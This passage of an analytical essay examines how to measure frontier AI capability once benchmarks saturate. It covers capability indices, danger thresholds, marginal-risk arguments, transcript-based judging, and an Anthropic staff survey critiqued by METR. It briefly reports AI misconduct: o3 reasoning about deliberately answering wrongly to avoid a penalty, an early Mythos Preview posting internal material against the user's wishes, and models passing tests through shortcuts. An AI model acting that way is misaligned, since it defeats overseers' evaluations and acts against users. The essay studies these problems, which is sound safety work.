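Lewis admits that this is far from conclusive. The steeper slopes could be real, in which case the index may have corrected for them properly. Older tests could also look shallow because most of the models in the data score near the tests' ceilings. Even if all the extra steepness had turned into false progress, growth would look only 1.5 to 2 times as fast, but 14 points a year is 2.3 times as fast as 6. Some of the acceleration may therefore be real, although the change in subject matter could account for more of the apparent speedup than the slopes alone. Epoch AI also acknowledges that its method for detecting accelerations looks for a single moment when progress sped up, so it may be a poor fit for gradual change.

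One commenter on Lewis's post wrote that "basically everyone who works on the metrics" agreed with it. Another questioned the contrast with temperature, because thermometers based on different physical effects can disagree everywhere except at the two points where their makers force them to match. Engineers deal with this by building models that predict the outcomes they need from what they can measure, and by constantly checking those models. This commenter would replace the question of general capability with narrower questions, such as how likely a model is to enable a bioterrorist to produce a new virus. An earlier post, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, similarly recommends tracking important milestones directly and comparing sample outputs side by side.

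Epoch AI claims less than the word "linear" suggests. It says an index value means nothing in isolation and that other things people care about may not be linear in index points. These caveats do not answer Lewis, because nobody has an independent measure of how impressive an improvement is. People's impressions sometimes contradict the scale. Ho and colleagues estimated that the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the gap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet many people had found the later step less impressive. They suggested that the many releases in between had made the later step less striking, or that there was too little data on the early models, whereas Lewis's explanation is that the distances never had a fixed meaning.

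On this evidence, Lewis is right about the distances, and it is safest to read Epoch AI's index as a ranking of models with only rough distances between them. A model 20 points ahead of another is almost certainly more capable, but a claim that progress has doubled in speed needs evidence beyond a second set of benchmarks built in the same years.

### What a danger threshold needs

A threshold does not require an interval scale. A thermometer with unevenly spaced markings still shows when water boils, if someone has marked the boiling point on it. Similarly, stretching or squeezing parts of the index would not move any model across a threshold marked on it. Uneven spacing does matter for forecasting when models will reach the threshold and for judging how far below it a model is.

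A scale built by comparing models with each other still has to be tied to a reference point outside it, because the ranking would look the same whether all the models could help to build a weapon or none could. In the discussion of the index's launch, Epoch AI's staff said that no value on it corresponded to human ability or to artificial general intelligence, and that they were working on linking it to measures that were easier to interpret.

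Epoch AI now has a chart that converts an index value into an expected score on each benchmark. Evaluators could make a similar chart for a safe exercise, such as breaking into a simulated network, that stands in for a dangerous task. They would choose several models with known index values, have each attempt the exercise many times, and fit a curve to the success rates.

For example, suppose models with index scores of 150, 155 and 160 succeed in about 2%, 5% and 12% of attempts. These rates fit a slope of 0.2 and a difficulty of 170, so a model at 170 should succeed half the time. An evaluator worried about attackers who would accept one success in 20 attempts would set the threshold at about 155. Waiting until models succeeded half the time would delay the warning by 15 index points, or about a year at the recent pace. With a slope of 0.08, the scores for 5% and 50% success would be 37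 points apart.

This would save a lot of work, because evaluators could run the expensive exercise on a few models and use cheaper tests to estimate how the others would perform. The estimates would be rough, since the index values of leading models are uncertain by about three points in either direction. In this example, a model at 160 could have a success rate anywhere from 7% to 20%.

The method also works only if models sometimes succeed. If every model fails every attempt, evaluators can tell that the exercise is too hard for the models, but not by how much. They can therefore locate the threshold only once the capability has begun to appear, unless they guess from easier tasks.

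A model's general index can be a poor guide to its success on a dangerous task if the model is much better at some kinds of task than others. In the example, a model with a general index of 155 should succeed 5% of the time. But if it is as good at attacking networks as a typical model at 165, it will succeed about 27% of the time, which could not be predicted from its general index.

Epoch AI tries to measure how a model's abilities differ across fields by using separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model at 160, but worse on other things. The general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI had to add 34 of them to build the cybersecurity index. Anyone who based a threshold for cyberattacks on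 the general index would therefore have been assuming that hacking ability rises in step with abilities such as coding and mathematics.

Epoch AI scales all the separate indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so they cannot show whether hacking ability has been growing faster than general ability over several years. This limitation matters for safety. The indices can still show that a particular model is unusually good at hacking, or that a group of models has suddenly jumped ahead.

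Specialised models are even harder to place. Epoch AI warns that they may receive low index values despite being very capable in their own field. A model trained only on genetic sequences might fail nearly every test of coding or general knowledge and still be useful for designing a virus, so a low index value doesn't show that such a model is safe.

One alternative is to give each model several scores. The *ADELE technical blog* describes ADeLe, a method that rates what each task demands on 18 dimensions. Evaluators can use the ratings to build a profile of a model's abilities. They can also check a benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is meant to measure. If a model is strong in virology and weak in planning, a profile would describe it better than an average could. But evaluators would need unsaturated tests for every ability that matters, and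 would still have to find out which combination of abilities is enough for the dangerous task.

Even a well-fitted link can go out of date. If a developer trains its next model heavily on finding software flaws, a curve fitted to earlier models will underestimate how often the new one succeeds. Evaluators would notice only if they ran the dangerous exercise on the new model, so they would still need an exercise it had not saturated. The index could help them decide which models to test first. A model close to the threshold, or with an unusually high score in the relevant field, should get the full exercise before release. Even models that seem well below the threshold need occasional checks that the curve still holds.

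## Is it enough to show that a new model is little more capable than an earlier one?

If a ranking of models shows that a new model is only slightly more capable than one already in use, one could argue that the new model is safe too, because people have used the earlier one without disaster. This argument from continuity doesn't need a test that the new model fails, so it seems to work even after existing tests are saturated.

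Developers use this kind of comparison to judge risk. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed very low alignment risk, the risk that a model does serious harm on its own initiative. It reasoned that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already given the same rating, and showed no new worrying traits.

Outside reviewers use the argument too. After the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that the model was very likely below Anthropic's thresholds, but said he would have had much more doubt based on the published evidence alone. Greenblatt relied heavily on the assumptions that there was some continuity with earlier models and that Opus 4.5 was not a big scale-up. Outsiders can't easily check the second assumption, and one reply suggested that Anthropic might have given Opus 4.5 much more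 reinforcement learning than its predecessors.

Company rules also use this comparison. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for a separate risk analysis when the company releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. For models that do not advance the frontier, the company may skip expensive work such as trials with people.

The argument assumes that the earlier model was safe, that any serious harm from it would have come to light by now, that the gap between the models is small on the ability that matters, and that danger rises smoothly with ability.

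### Was the earlier model safe?

Anthropic carried over Fable 5's alignment risk rating of "very low" to Opus 5. On 1 September, less than six weeks after releasing Opus 5, it raised its estimate of alignment risk to "low", citing newly disclosed incidents in its models' cybersecurity tests.

Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview had already surprised Anthropic in a similar way. The company recorded a few dozen significant incidents while its staff were using them. In one, the model posted internal technical material publicly against the user's wishes. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky these versions were when it began using them. They had seemed less risky than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of how models choose to behave. The added risk came from their greater ability and the wider access staff gave them, so a model can behave better than its predecessor in tests and still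 be more dangerous in use.

The two models may also be released under different conditions. In May, Anthropic justified its verdict on Claude Opus 4.8 partly on the grounds that the model was no more capable than Mythos Preview. But only vetted partners could use Mythos Preview, and a period without incidents among a few trusted users is weak evidence about a model sold to the general public.

Released models have also been seriously misused. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month in 2025. Later that year, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. Neither was a catastrophe, but they show that harm can follow a release that seemed acceptable at the time.

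A short period without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that a model is safe. Fable 5 had been available for less than two months when Anthropic used it as the comparison for Opus 5. Suppose one model has a 10% chance per year of enabling a catastrophe and another has a 0.1% chance. The chance of two months without a catastrophe is 98.3% for the first and 99.98% for the second, so observing two such months hardly helps to distinguish them. Preparing a biological attack could also take longer than two months.

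### How small is the gap?

Two models can differ only slightly in general capability but greatly in a dangerous skill. R&D World reports that Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and Mythos Preview scored 158.3. That difference is about two and a half months of progress at the rate before Mythos Preview, yet R&D World describes the gap in cyber ability as vast.

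Danger doesn't always rise smoothly either. On CyberGym, the test of reproducing known software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. But when Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview later did so very reliably. (The later test left out some of the browser's defences.)

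Such jumps are likely in attacks with many steps, because small gains in reliability compound, as they do on long software projects. If a model's success rate on each of 20 steps rises from 80% to 88%, it completes the whole attack more than six times as often.

Saturation makes it hard to measure the gap between two models. Anthropic did not test Opus 5's biological abilities in trials with people because it judged the model weaker than Claude Mythos 5. Yet Opus 5 did about as well on the automated tests, and sometimes slightly better. Part of the evidence for Anthropic's judgment was a small experiment that gave a model 24 hours and $10,000 to try to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one.

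Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, producing 17 unranked designs the first time and none the second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. These results support Anthropic's ranking, but they come from only three runs. Saturation weakens the argument from continuity. If developers use cheap tests to decide which models need expensive ones, two models near the ceiling of the cheap tests will look alike even if one is much more dangerous.

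### The slope of an index as a warning

If capability has been rising along a straight line, the next model should be close to that line. A model well above it breaks the continuity that the argument depends on. Anthropic began checking for this with Mythos Preview.

The method uses item response theory to put about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks on one scale. Anthropic then plots its own models against time, keeping only those that beat all earlier ones. It picks one model as a breakpoint, fits one line before it and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means capability is rising twice as fast after the breakpoint as before it.

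For Mythos Preview, the ratio of later to earlier growth ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 across three choices of breakpoint. *Over eight months of progress in two* compares the growth rates behind these ratios. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year in the fit with the lowest ratio, and from 15.7 to 67.4 in the fit with the highest. The earlier rates are almost identical, so the ratios differ almost entirely because of the later rates, which are based on very few models. Mythos Preview's own position was also uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure it well.

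The slope also depends on which models are included. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend, or about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview but scored lower, was only 1 point above the trend. Looking only at generally available models would therefore have shown little sign of acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, when METR studied the pace of research at Anthropic in November, adding unreleased models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

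Even a clear bend does not establish that AI caused it, and Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research requires a plausible link to the automation of research as well as a doubled pace. In April, Anthropic argued that the bend did not meet it:

- Interviews with its staff traced the gains to human research, though the company could not publish the details.
- Staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this less than doubled overall progress, because research also needs computing power. Doubling it would take roughly ten times as much help.
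- Several early reports of major discoveries by the model turned out to be exaggerated.

Anthropic also pointed out that the slope lags by one model. The rise up to Mythos Preview could reflect help from earlier models but not from Mythos Preview itself, which had not yet contributed to its successors.

The bend was still a useful warning, since seven months later Anthropic said it had met the threshold. But it could not have been conclusive in April, when the same data were consistent with anything from slightly less than double the old rate to more than four times it. And a steady slope would not have been reassuring about biology or cyberattacks, because a model that improves at a constant rate will eventually cross any fixed threshold, even without a bend.

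### When added risk is the right measure

The argument from continuity is one kind of argument about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what existing models or tools already allow. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the technology of an earlier year, a company's previous model and a competitor's model. The safety policies of at least six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to competitors' models in some way.

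The answer can depend on the baseline. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success with the technology of 2023, an 8% chance with the models now on sale, and a 9% chance with a new model. The new model adds eight percentage points compared with 2023 technology, but only one compared with the models now on sale. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons uses a fixed baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

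Comparing a new model with current ones is right when deciding whether withholding it would change anything. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, a would-be attacker whom one company turns away can use that instead. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore treats the added risk as minimal when an open model only repeats abilities that are cheap and available elsewhere. A comparison may also be possible when an absolute measure is not. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing a new AI system with the process it would replace when nobody can establish the correct results for either.

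For misuse, Williams and colleagues say this defence works only if the attacker knows about the other model and can easily switch to it, and the two models are no more useful together than apart. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths.

The defence is much weaker for accidents and for models that act on their own. *Marginal risk is BS* gives the example of a careless laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If nine such laboratories already exist, the chance that at least one starts a pandemic in a given month is about 8.6%, and a tenth raises it to 9.6%. The tenth laboratory adds almost as much danger as the first did, even though the danger was already high.

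### How small steps add up

A baseline that includes the latest models rises with every release. Alaga and Chen (2025) warn in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* that each model can then seem safe by comparison while the combined danger becomes unacceptable. They found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used.

If a company allows each release to be up to 10% more dangerous than the last, the twelfth release could be 1.1¹² ≈ 3.1 times as dangerous as the original model. At that level, an attack that succeeded once in 50 attempts with the original model would succeed about once in 16. Each 10% increase is also larger than the one before, so the twelfth release could add almost three times as much danger as the first. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths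 from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

A developer could make twelve releases in a short time. Anthropic released at least ten models between February and November 2026, though several did not surpass its best earlier model and so would not have raised the total. Each gain could also be too small to detect. Index values are uncertain by about three points, so four successive gains of three points could each be mistaken for noise, even though together they would amount to most of a year's progress.

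A fixed limit on total risk would stop the drift, but few companies have a clear one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve companies' policies, and all scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Another solution is the principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Because this allows no increase in risk, risk cannot build up from one system to the next.

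Anthropic's policy partly protects against drift by requiring a risk report every three to six months that covers all its public models and assesses the absolute risk remaining after safeguards. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and an independent trust must approve the report. Between reports, however, the policy has Anthropic compare each new model with every model whose risks it has already analysed, including in a system card, so the reference point can rise with each release.

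### What a comparison can decide

Two kinds of comparison with an earlier model are fairly safe. First, if full testing placed the earlier model below a threshold, that result still applies to a new model that is no more capable in the relevant ability and has equally strong safeguards. Developers can then reserve trials with people for models that might be more capable than the earlier one. Second, if the earlier model already needs safeguards, a more capable model needs them too. Anthropic used this second argument when it kept its biological protections for Opus 5 without establishing whether the model had crossed the lower biological threshold.

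A model slightly more capable than one that seemed safe is hard to judge, because the comparison does not show how far the earlier model was below the threshold for dangerous capability. A developer should also measure the gap from the last model it tested in full, rather than from the last release. If each of the three releases after that test were 10% more capable than the one before, the latest would be 33% more capable than the tested model. The original safety finding would then hold only if the threshold were more than 33% above the tested model's capability.

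## Can more be learned from tests that models already pass?

A new model and an earlier one get nearly the same score on a saturated test, so a developer can't use the scores to measure the gap between them. But the models may have solved the tasks very differently, and their transcripts can show this. A transcript is the full record of a model's work on a task, including its reasoning, messages and use of tools, but the score shows only whether it passed. If one model finds a software flaw in four steps and another needs 200, the first is probably more capable, although both pass.

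### What a pass or fail leaves out

Failed attempts differ in how close they came to success. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 154,000 attempts at programming tasks by 38 models and tracked how much of a known correct fix was still missing as each attempt went on. The measure starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the model has reproduced the whole fix, so a model that stops at 0.2 has reproduced most of the fix even if it fails. A rise means the model has undone something useful. Models with similar scores backtracked at different rates and divided their effort differently between editing and testing. The measure compares text with a collection of verified fixes, so it can underrate a correct solution that differs from them.

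Attempts that pass a test can still vary in quality. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the benchmark's automatic tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions. METR does not treat this as a fundamental limit on the models' ability, because they had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

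Models sometimes pass a test without doing the work it was meant to measure. CORE-Bench Hard asks a model to rerun the code behind a scientific paper and report a result. For *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read transcripts from the benchmark's 45 tasks and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as an answer that the model could copy from an existing file. Weaker models had rarely got far enough to expose these flaws. After repairs and some new tasks, the benchmark was still saturated, with the best system at 100% and the next four at 97.4%.

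Flawed tasks can also hide ability. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in a test of airline customer service. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that models solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. In one transcript, for example, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because a high score would bring a penalty.

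Few evaluators have time to read every transcript. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends reading a sample, including attempts that barely passed or failed. A language model can also read the transcripts, as one did for 1,634 of them in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) project. A model used this way may be as unreliable as the test, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that spotting a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than doing the task. They recommend checking a sample of the model's judgements against human ones.

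### Is tidy work a sign of ability?

In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) scored 1,136 successful attempts at programming tasks by how closely they resembled other successful attempts and how orderly they were. They classed 10.7% of the attempts as lucky, for example because the model repeated similar edits until one worked or never checked its fix. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models.

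These quality scores are a poor guide to ability. GPT-4o solved the fewest tasks (34.9%) but ranked third for quality, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 77.3% and ranked sixth. The order was the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved, which suggests that GPT-4o did not rank third just because it solved only the easier tasks. *ClawTrack* (2026), a similar study of AI agents, reported a correlation of 0.466 between process quality and success, so quality accounted for only about 22% of the variation.

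Both studies judged transcripts by standards people had chosen in advance. To estimate ability, an evaluator needs to find the features of a transcript that correlate with success on harder tasks, whether or not they look like good practice.

### Predicting success on harder tasks

The October 2026 study *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, by LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and others, tested whether more can be learned from tasks that models already solve. The researchers simulated saturation with past results. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group to make predictions about the next. A task counted as saturated if the three best earlier models had all solved it. The researchers drew up to 100 such tasks in each field and kept only the transcripts of correct solutions, so the new models' scores on these tasks could not inform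 the predictions.

The researchers aimed to predict each new model's ability on the remaining, harder tasks, and they estimated that ability with item response theory. The main results cover 16 models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026. All were models that anyone can download, because companies with closed models usually hide the models' reasoning. The tasks came from science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, including those in Cybench.

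The researchers compared four ways of reading the transcripts:

- counting simple features, such as length, tool calls and words that express doubt;
- converting each transcript into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content;
- having a language model rate each transcript from 1 to 10;
- showing a language model two correct solutions to the same task and asking which came from the more capable model.

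The last method is pairwise judging. The judge was one of the three best earlier models, and it saw each pair in both orders. Comparisons between earlier models, whose abilities were already known, showed how strongly its preferences depended on ability:

log(odds that the judge prefers A to B) = k × (ability of A − ability of B)

Suppose that k is 1.3 and that the judge prefers a new model to an earlier one in 79 of 100 comparisons. The study adds one to each side's count to avoid infinite odds, so the logarithm of the odds is log(80/22), or about 1.3. Dividing this by k makes the new model about one unit more capable than the earlier one. The final estimate averages many such results and pulls them slightly towards the mean of the earlier models.

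The baseline simply assigned that mean to every new model. The table gives the average squared error of each method, so lower is better:

| Method | Coding | Cybersecurity | Science | Mathematics | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.14 | 1.39 | 0.65 | 1.32 | 1.37 |
| Simple features | 0.70 | 1.57 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Embeddings | 1.69 | 1.29 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.01 |
| Single ratings | 1.41 | 1.48 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
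| Pairwise judging | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging reduced error by a factor of 5.3 relative to the baseline. It was typically off by about half a unit, compared with 1.2 units for the baseline. On a task with a slope of 1, half a unit is the difference between a 50% and a 62% chance of success.

Single ratings were not significantly better than the baseline on the study's main statistical test, which penalises confident mistakes. They were better on squared error alone, so they probably contain some information, but not enough to rely on. Even pairwise judging was significantly better than the baseline only in coding and cybersecurity. This fits the view in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) that transcripts are most useful when a model takes many steps with tools.

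The baseline is easy to beat, however, because it assumes that new models are no better on average than old ones. In coding, the study's overall ability estimates average about 0.3 for the late 2025 models and 1.3 for the early 2026 models. Predicting 1.3 for every early 2026 model would have given a squared error of about 0.1, close to pairwise judging's 0.11 for the same models. The comparison is rough because the study scored its predictions against estimates from the harder tasks alone. Still, much of the improvement over the baseline may come from detecting how far the new models had advanced on average, and less from telling them apart. Detecting that advance is valuable for safety because nobody knows its size beforehand.

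An example from the study shows how comparing answers can work better than rating them, and how it can mislead. Two models correctly answered a physics question about the possible energies of a quantum system. The stronger model derived the result, while the other just called it "classic". A judge gave both answers a 6 when rating them separately, but preferred the stronger model's answer when comparing them side by side, in either order. However, the judge missed a mistake in the derivation. It had rewarded the presence of a derivation, so models might look weaker if their developer trained them to write short answers.

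### What the judge needs to see

In a smaller version of the experiment, with up to 40 tasks per field, the researchers hid parts of the transcripts. Hiding the reasoning raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding, from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science, where the predictions became worse than the baseline. In mathematics the error rose from 0.31 to 0.51, but that increase could be due to chance.

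Hiding tool use raised the error from 0.20 to 0.79 in cybersecurity but made no difference in coding, although tool use fills about half of the transcript in both fields. The science and mathematics tasks involved no tools. Hiding the messages had no significant effect in any field.

The position of the evidence in the transcript mattered less. In coding and mathematics, the judge did not need any particular third of the transcript. In cybersecurity, removing the last third reduced the judge's performance most, perhaps because that is where the attack succeeds.

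Outside evaluators can rarely read the reasoning of closed models, which include the most capable ones. The researchers therefore tested pairwise judging on coding with all reasoning hidden, and it beat the baseline for all six closed models they tried, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but coding is the field where predictions made without the reasoning kept the largest advantage over the baseline. For cybersecurity, and even more for science, a government tester would probably need the developer to share the reasoning.

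Judging a whole generation of models in one field cost between $55 and $105, far less than timing people on new tasks. In coding and cybersecurity, using a tenth of the tasks cost about $6 and was enough to beat the baseline.

### When a new kind of model arrives

The researchers also applied the method to earlier periods in science and mathematics. It failed to beat the baseline in four of ten cases: science in late 2024, and mathematics in early 2024, early 2025 and early 2026. The early 2026 result shows that the problem also affects recent models. More evidence only increases a consistently biased judge's confidence in the wrong answer, and in that case the predictions got worse as the judge was given more tasks.

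The worst failure of pairwise judging was in mathematics in early 2025, when reasoning models first appeared among the models to predict. The average squared error was 0.24 for three non-reasoning models and 6.20 for five reasoning models, which the judges placed 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. The judges were models from late 2024 and may have mistaken long passages of self-correction for weakness. But hiding the reasoning only reduced the error to 3.37, and that improvement could be due to chance. In science, the method still beat the baseline in the same period.

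Underestimates this large would matter a great deal in a safety decision. On a task with a slope of 1, a model that seemed to have a 10% chance of success would really have a 48% to 69% chance. A developer could conclude that the model was safely below a threshold it had already crossed. This mistake would happen after a new training method had made past experience a poor guide, which is when a warning is most needed.

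Pairwise judging seems to work even when a new model is a large advance. In the main experiment, it was no less accurate for models far above the best earlier one, whereas the errors of the other methods grew. A change in how models work is harder to handle. Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that a benchmark supports a claim about ability only for systems on which someone has validated it, and that the same score can justify different conclusions about systems trained in different ways. The same applies to a judge's preferences. A developer knows when it has changed its training method and should then distrust predictions calibrated on models trained the old way, but outsiders may not know about the change.

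The method works best in coding and cybersecurity, but its good results there go back only to late 2025, when reasoning models were already common. They don't show whether the method would still work after a change like the arrival of reasoning models.

Pairwise judging may also be less accurate under real saturation than under simulated saturation. In the main experiment, some new models still failed tasks that counted as saturated. When the researchers kept only tasks that every model had solved, pairwise judging's error rose from 19% of the baseline's to 49%. The figure was 19% in coding and 40% in cybersecurity, but 118% in science, where pairwise judging did worse than the baseline.

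### An absolute measure or a ranking?

Pairwise judging produces a ranking calibrated on older models. Models and tasks share one scale, so a model's position also predicts how often it will succeed on a harder task of known difficulty. If one of those tasks were a realistic exercise in breaking into a network, the prediction would be directly relevant to a danger threshold. But evaluators can place the exercise on the scale only if earlier models have sometimes succeeded at it, a limit that also applies to the Epoch Capabilities Index.

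The calibration also becomes less accurate as its reference models age. These are earlier models whose abilities evaluators measured on tasks the models partly failed. Evaluators can compare the first generation that saturates every test with these models, but they would have to compare the next generation with the same older models or with models whose abilities had only been predicted. In science, the error for the early 2026 models was 0.25 with reference models from the previous half-year, 0.47 with those from the half-year before that, and 10.39 with models from 2023. Transcripts can therefore keep a saturated test useful for perhaps another six months to a year, but evaluators still have to build harder tests in that time.

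To rule out a dangerous capability, a developer needs confidence that the model is no more capable than estimated. The method's worst known errors were underestimates, so a low prediction is weak evidence of safety, but a high one is a good reason to run the expensive tests. Anthropic could have used such a comparison before deciding to skip biology trials with people for Claude Opus 5.

It is unknown whether this method would work for biology. In the study, coding and cybersecurity transcripts predicted ability in science and mathematics about as well as those fields' own transcripts did, but science and mathematics transcripts did not do the same for coding and cybersecurity. Transcripts of long practical tasks might therefore reveal something about abilities that evaluators cannot safely test. But the science tasks were written questions, and none of the four fields included laboratory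 work or planning a biological attack.

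## Can expert judgement replace a test score?

Time horizons, rankings and transcript comparisons all need tasks that models sometimes fail, or earlier models that evaluators measured on such tasks. People who work with a model every day can judge it without either. The clearest case of a developer relying on such judgement is Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company's threshold was the ability to do an entry-level researcher's whole job. The model had passed most of the automated tests for this, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

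### What Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic surveyed people on whether there was a more than 50% chance that better scaffolding and tools could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Its earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models. This one included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. Anthropic acknowledged that people who use a model less also know less about what it can do.

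Eleven of the 16 thought a replacement unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job. Several of these five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or took a more pessimistic view on reflection. The published result was that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

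Anthropic had set no pass mark in advance. It said only that it would expect a model above the threshold to get many yes answers across most or all of its research areas. Three months earlier, it had at least stated a rule for Claude Opus 4.5, which would count as below the threshold if most of the surveyed staff thought it couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and most put their productivity gain at less than threefold. A model with five yes answers out of 16 would still have met the first condition.

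Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all the company's models, lists the survey among the evidence that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low". Anthropic also published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. It therefore did not rely on the survey alone, although the survey was the main evidence for the finding about capability.

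### METR's objections

METR examined this argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. The lowest answer to the crucial question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 45%.

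The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Staff saw ASL-4, Anthropic's label for the next tier of safeguards, in the survey's title, and read in the opening line that the survey was a main input to the decision about it. The heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could lead people to understate the model's abilities. It had a similar worry about the follow-up, because Anthropic had contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, and people may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had access only to the summaries.

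Zvi Mowshowitz was more suspicious, and asked in *Claude Opus 4.6* whether the follow-up amounted to reminding the five how important it was not to answer yes. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it did. Anthropic could have avoided the question by following up with all 16, since some of those who answered "unlikely" may have misread the threshold too.

One of the five never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR (2026) listed this among the significant problems when it summarised its review in May. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after follow-up, and one did not answer directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

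METR also disputed what Anthropic inferred from the survey about the level of risk. A model that can't replace a junior researcher may still speed up research enormously. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, the dangers that worry Anthropic could still arise. Anthropic had also treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for other fields, without arguing that AI research would be automated before, say, weapons research. METR thought this was probably true but needed evidence.

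Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model, and on several months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. Developers can't use a record of public use to justify releasing a model, because that record only exists after the release.

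The review was only partly independent because Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, although it removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to let a developer redact sensitive information but not block a review.

### Sixteen answers and one wide category

If a share p of comparable staff would answer yes, the chance that 16 people picked at random all answer no is (1 − p)¹⁶. This falls to 5% when p is about 17%. No yes answers out of 16 is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with about one in six such staff thinking that the model could do the job. The bound changes with the way one counts the disputed answers:

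| How the answers count | Yes answers | Upper bound on the share who would say yes |
|---|---|---|
| As Anthropic reported them | 0 of 16 | 17% |
| Missing answer left out | 0 of 15 | 18% |
| Missing answer counted as yes | 1 of 16 | 26% |
| Original answers, before the follow-up | 5 of 16 | 55% |

These figures assume a random sample, which Anthropic's was not.

A bigger survey would have lowered the bound without fixing the main problem, which was the answer options. If 1,600 people had all ticked the lowest box, at most 0.2% of such staff would be likely to say yes, but all of those surveyed might still think there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher. METR therefore rated the sample size a minor issue and the answer options a significant one.

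The original answers contained more information than the final count. If "unlikely" meant a 5% chance, "likely" 60%, and "already possible" 95%, the average across the 16 would have been about 27%. The follow-up may well have corrected misunderstandings, but it replaced that spread of opinion with a statement that all or nearly all of them put the chance below 50%.

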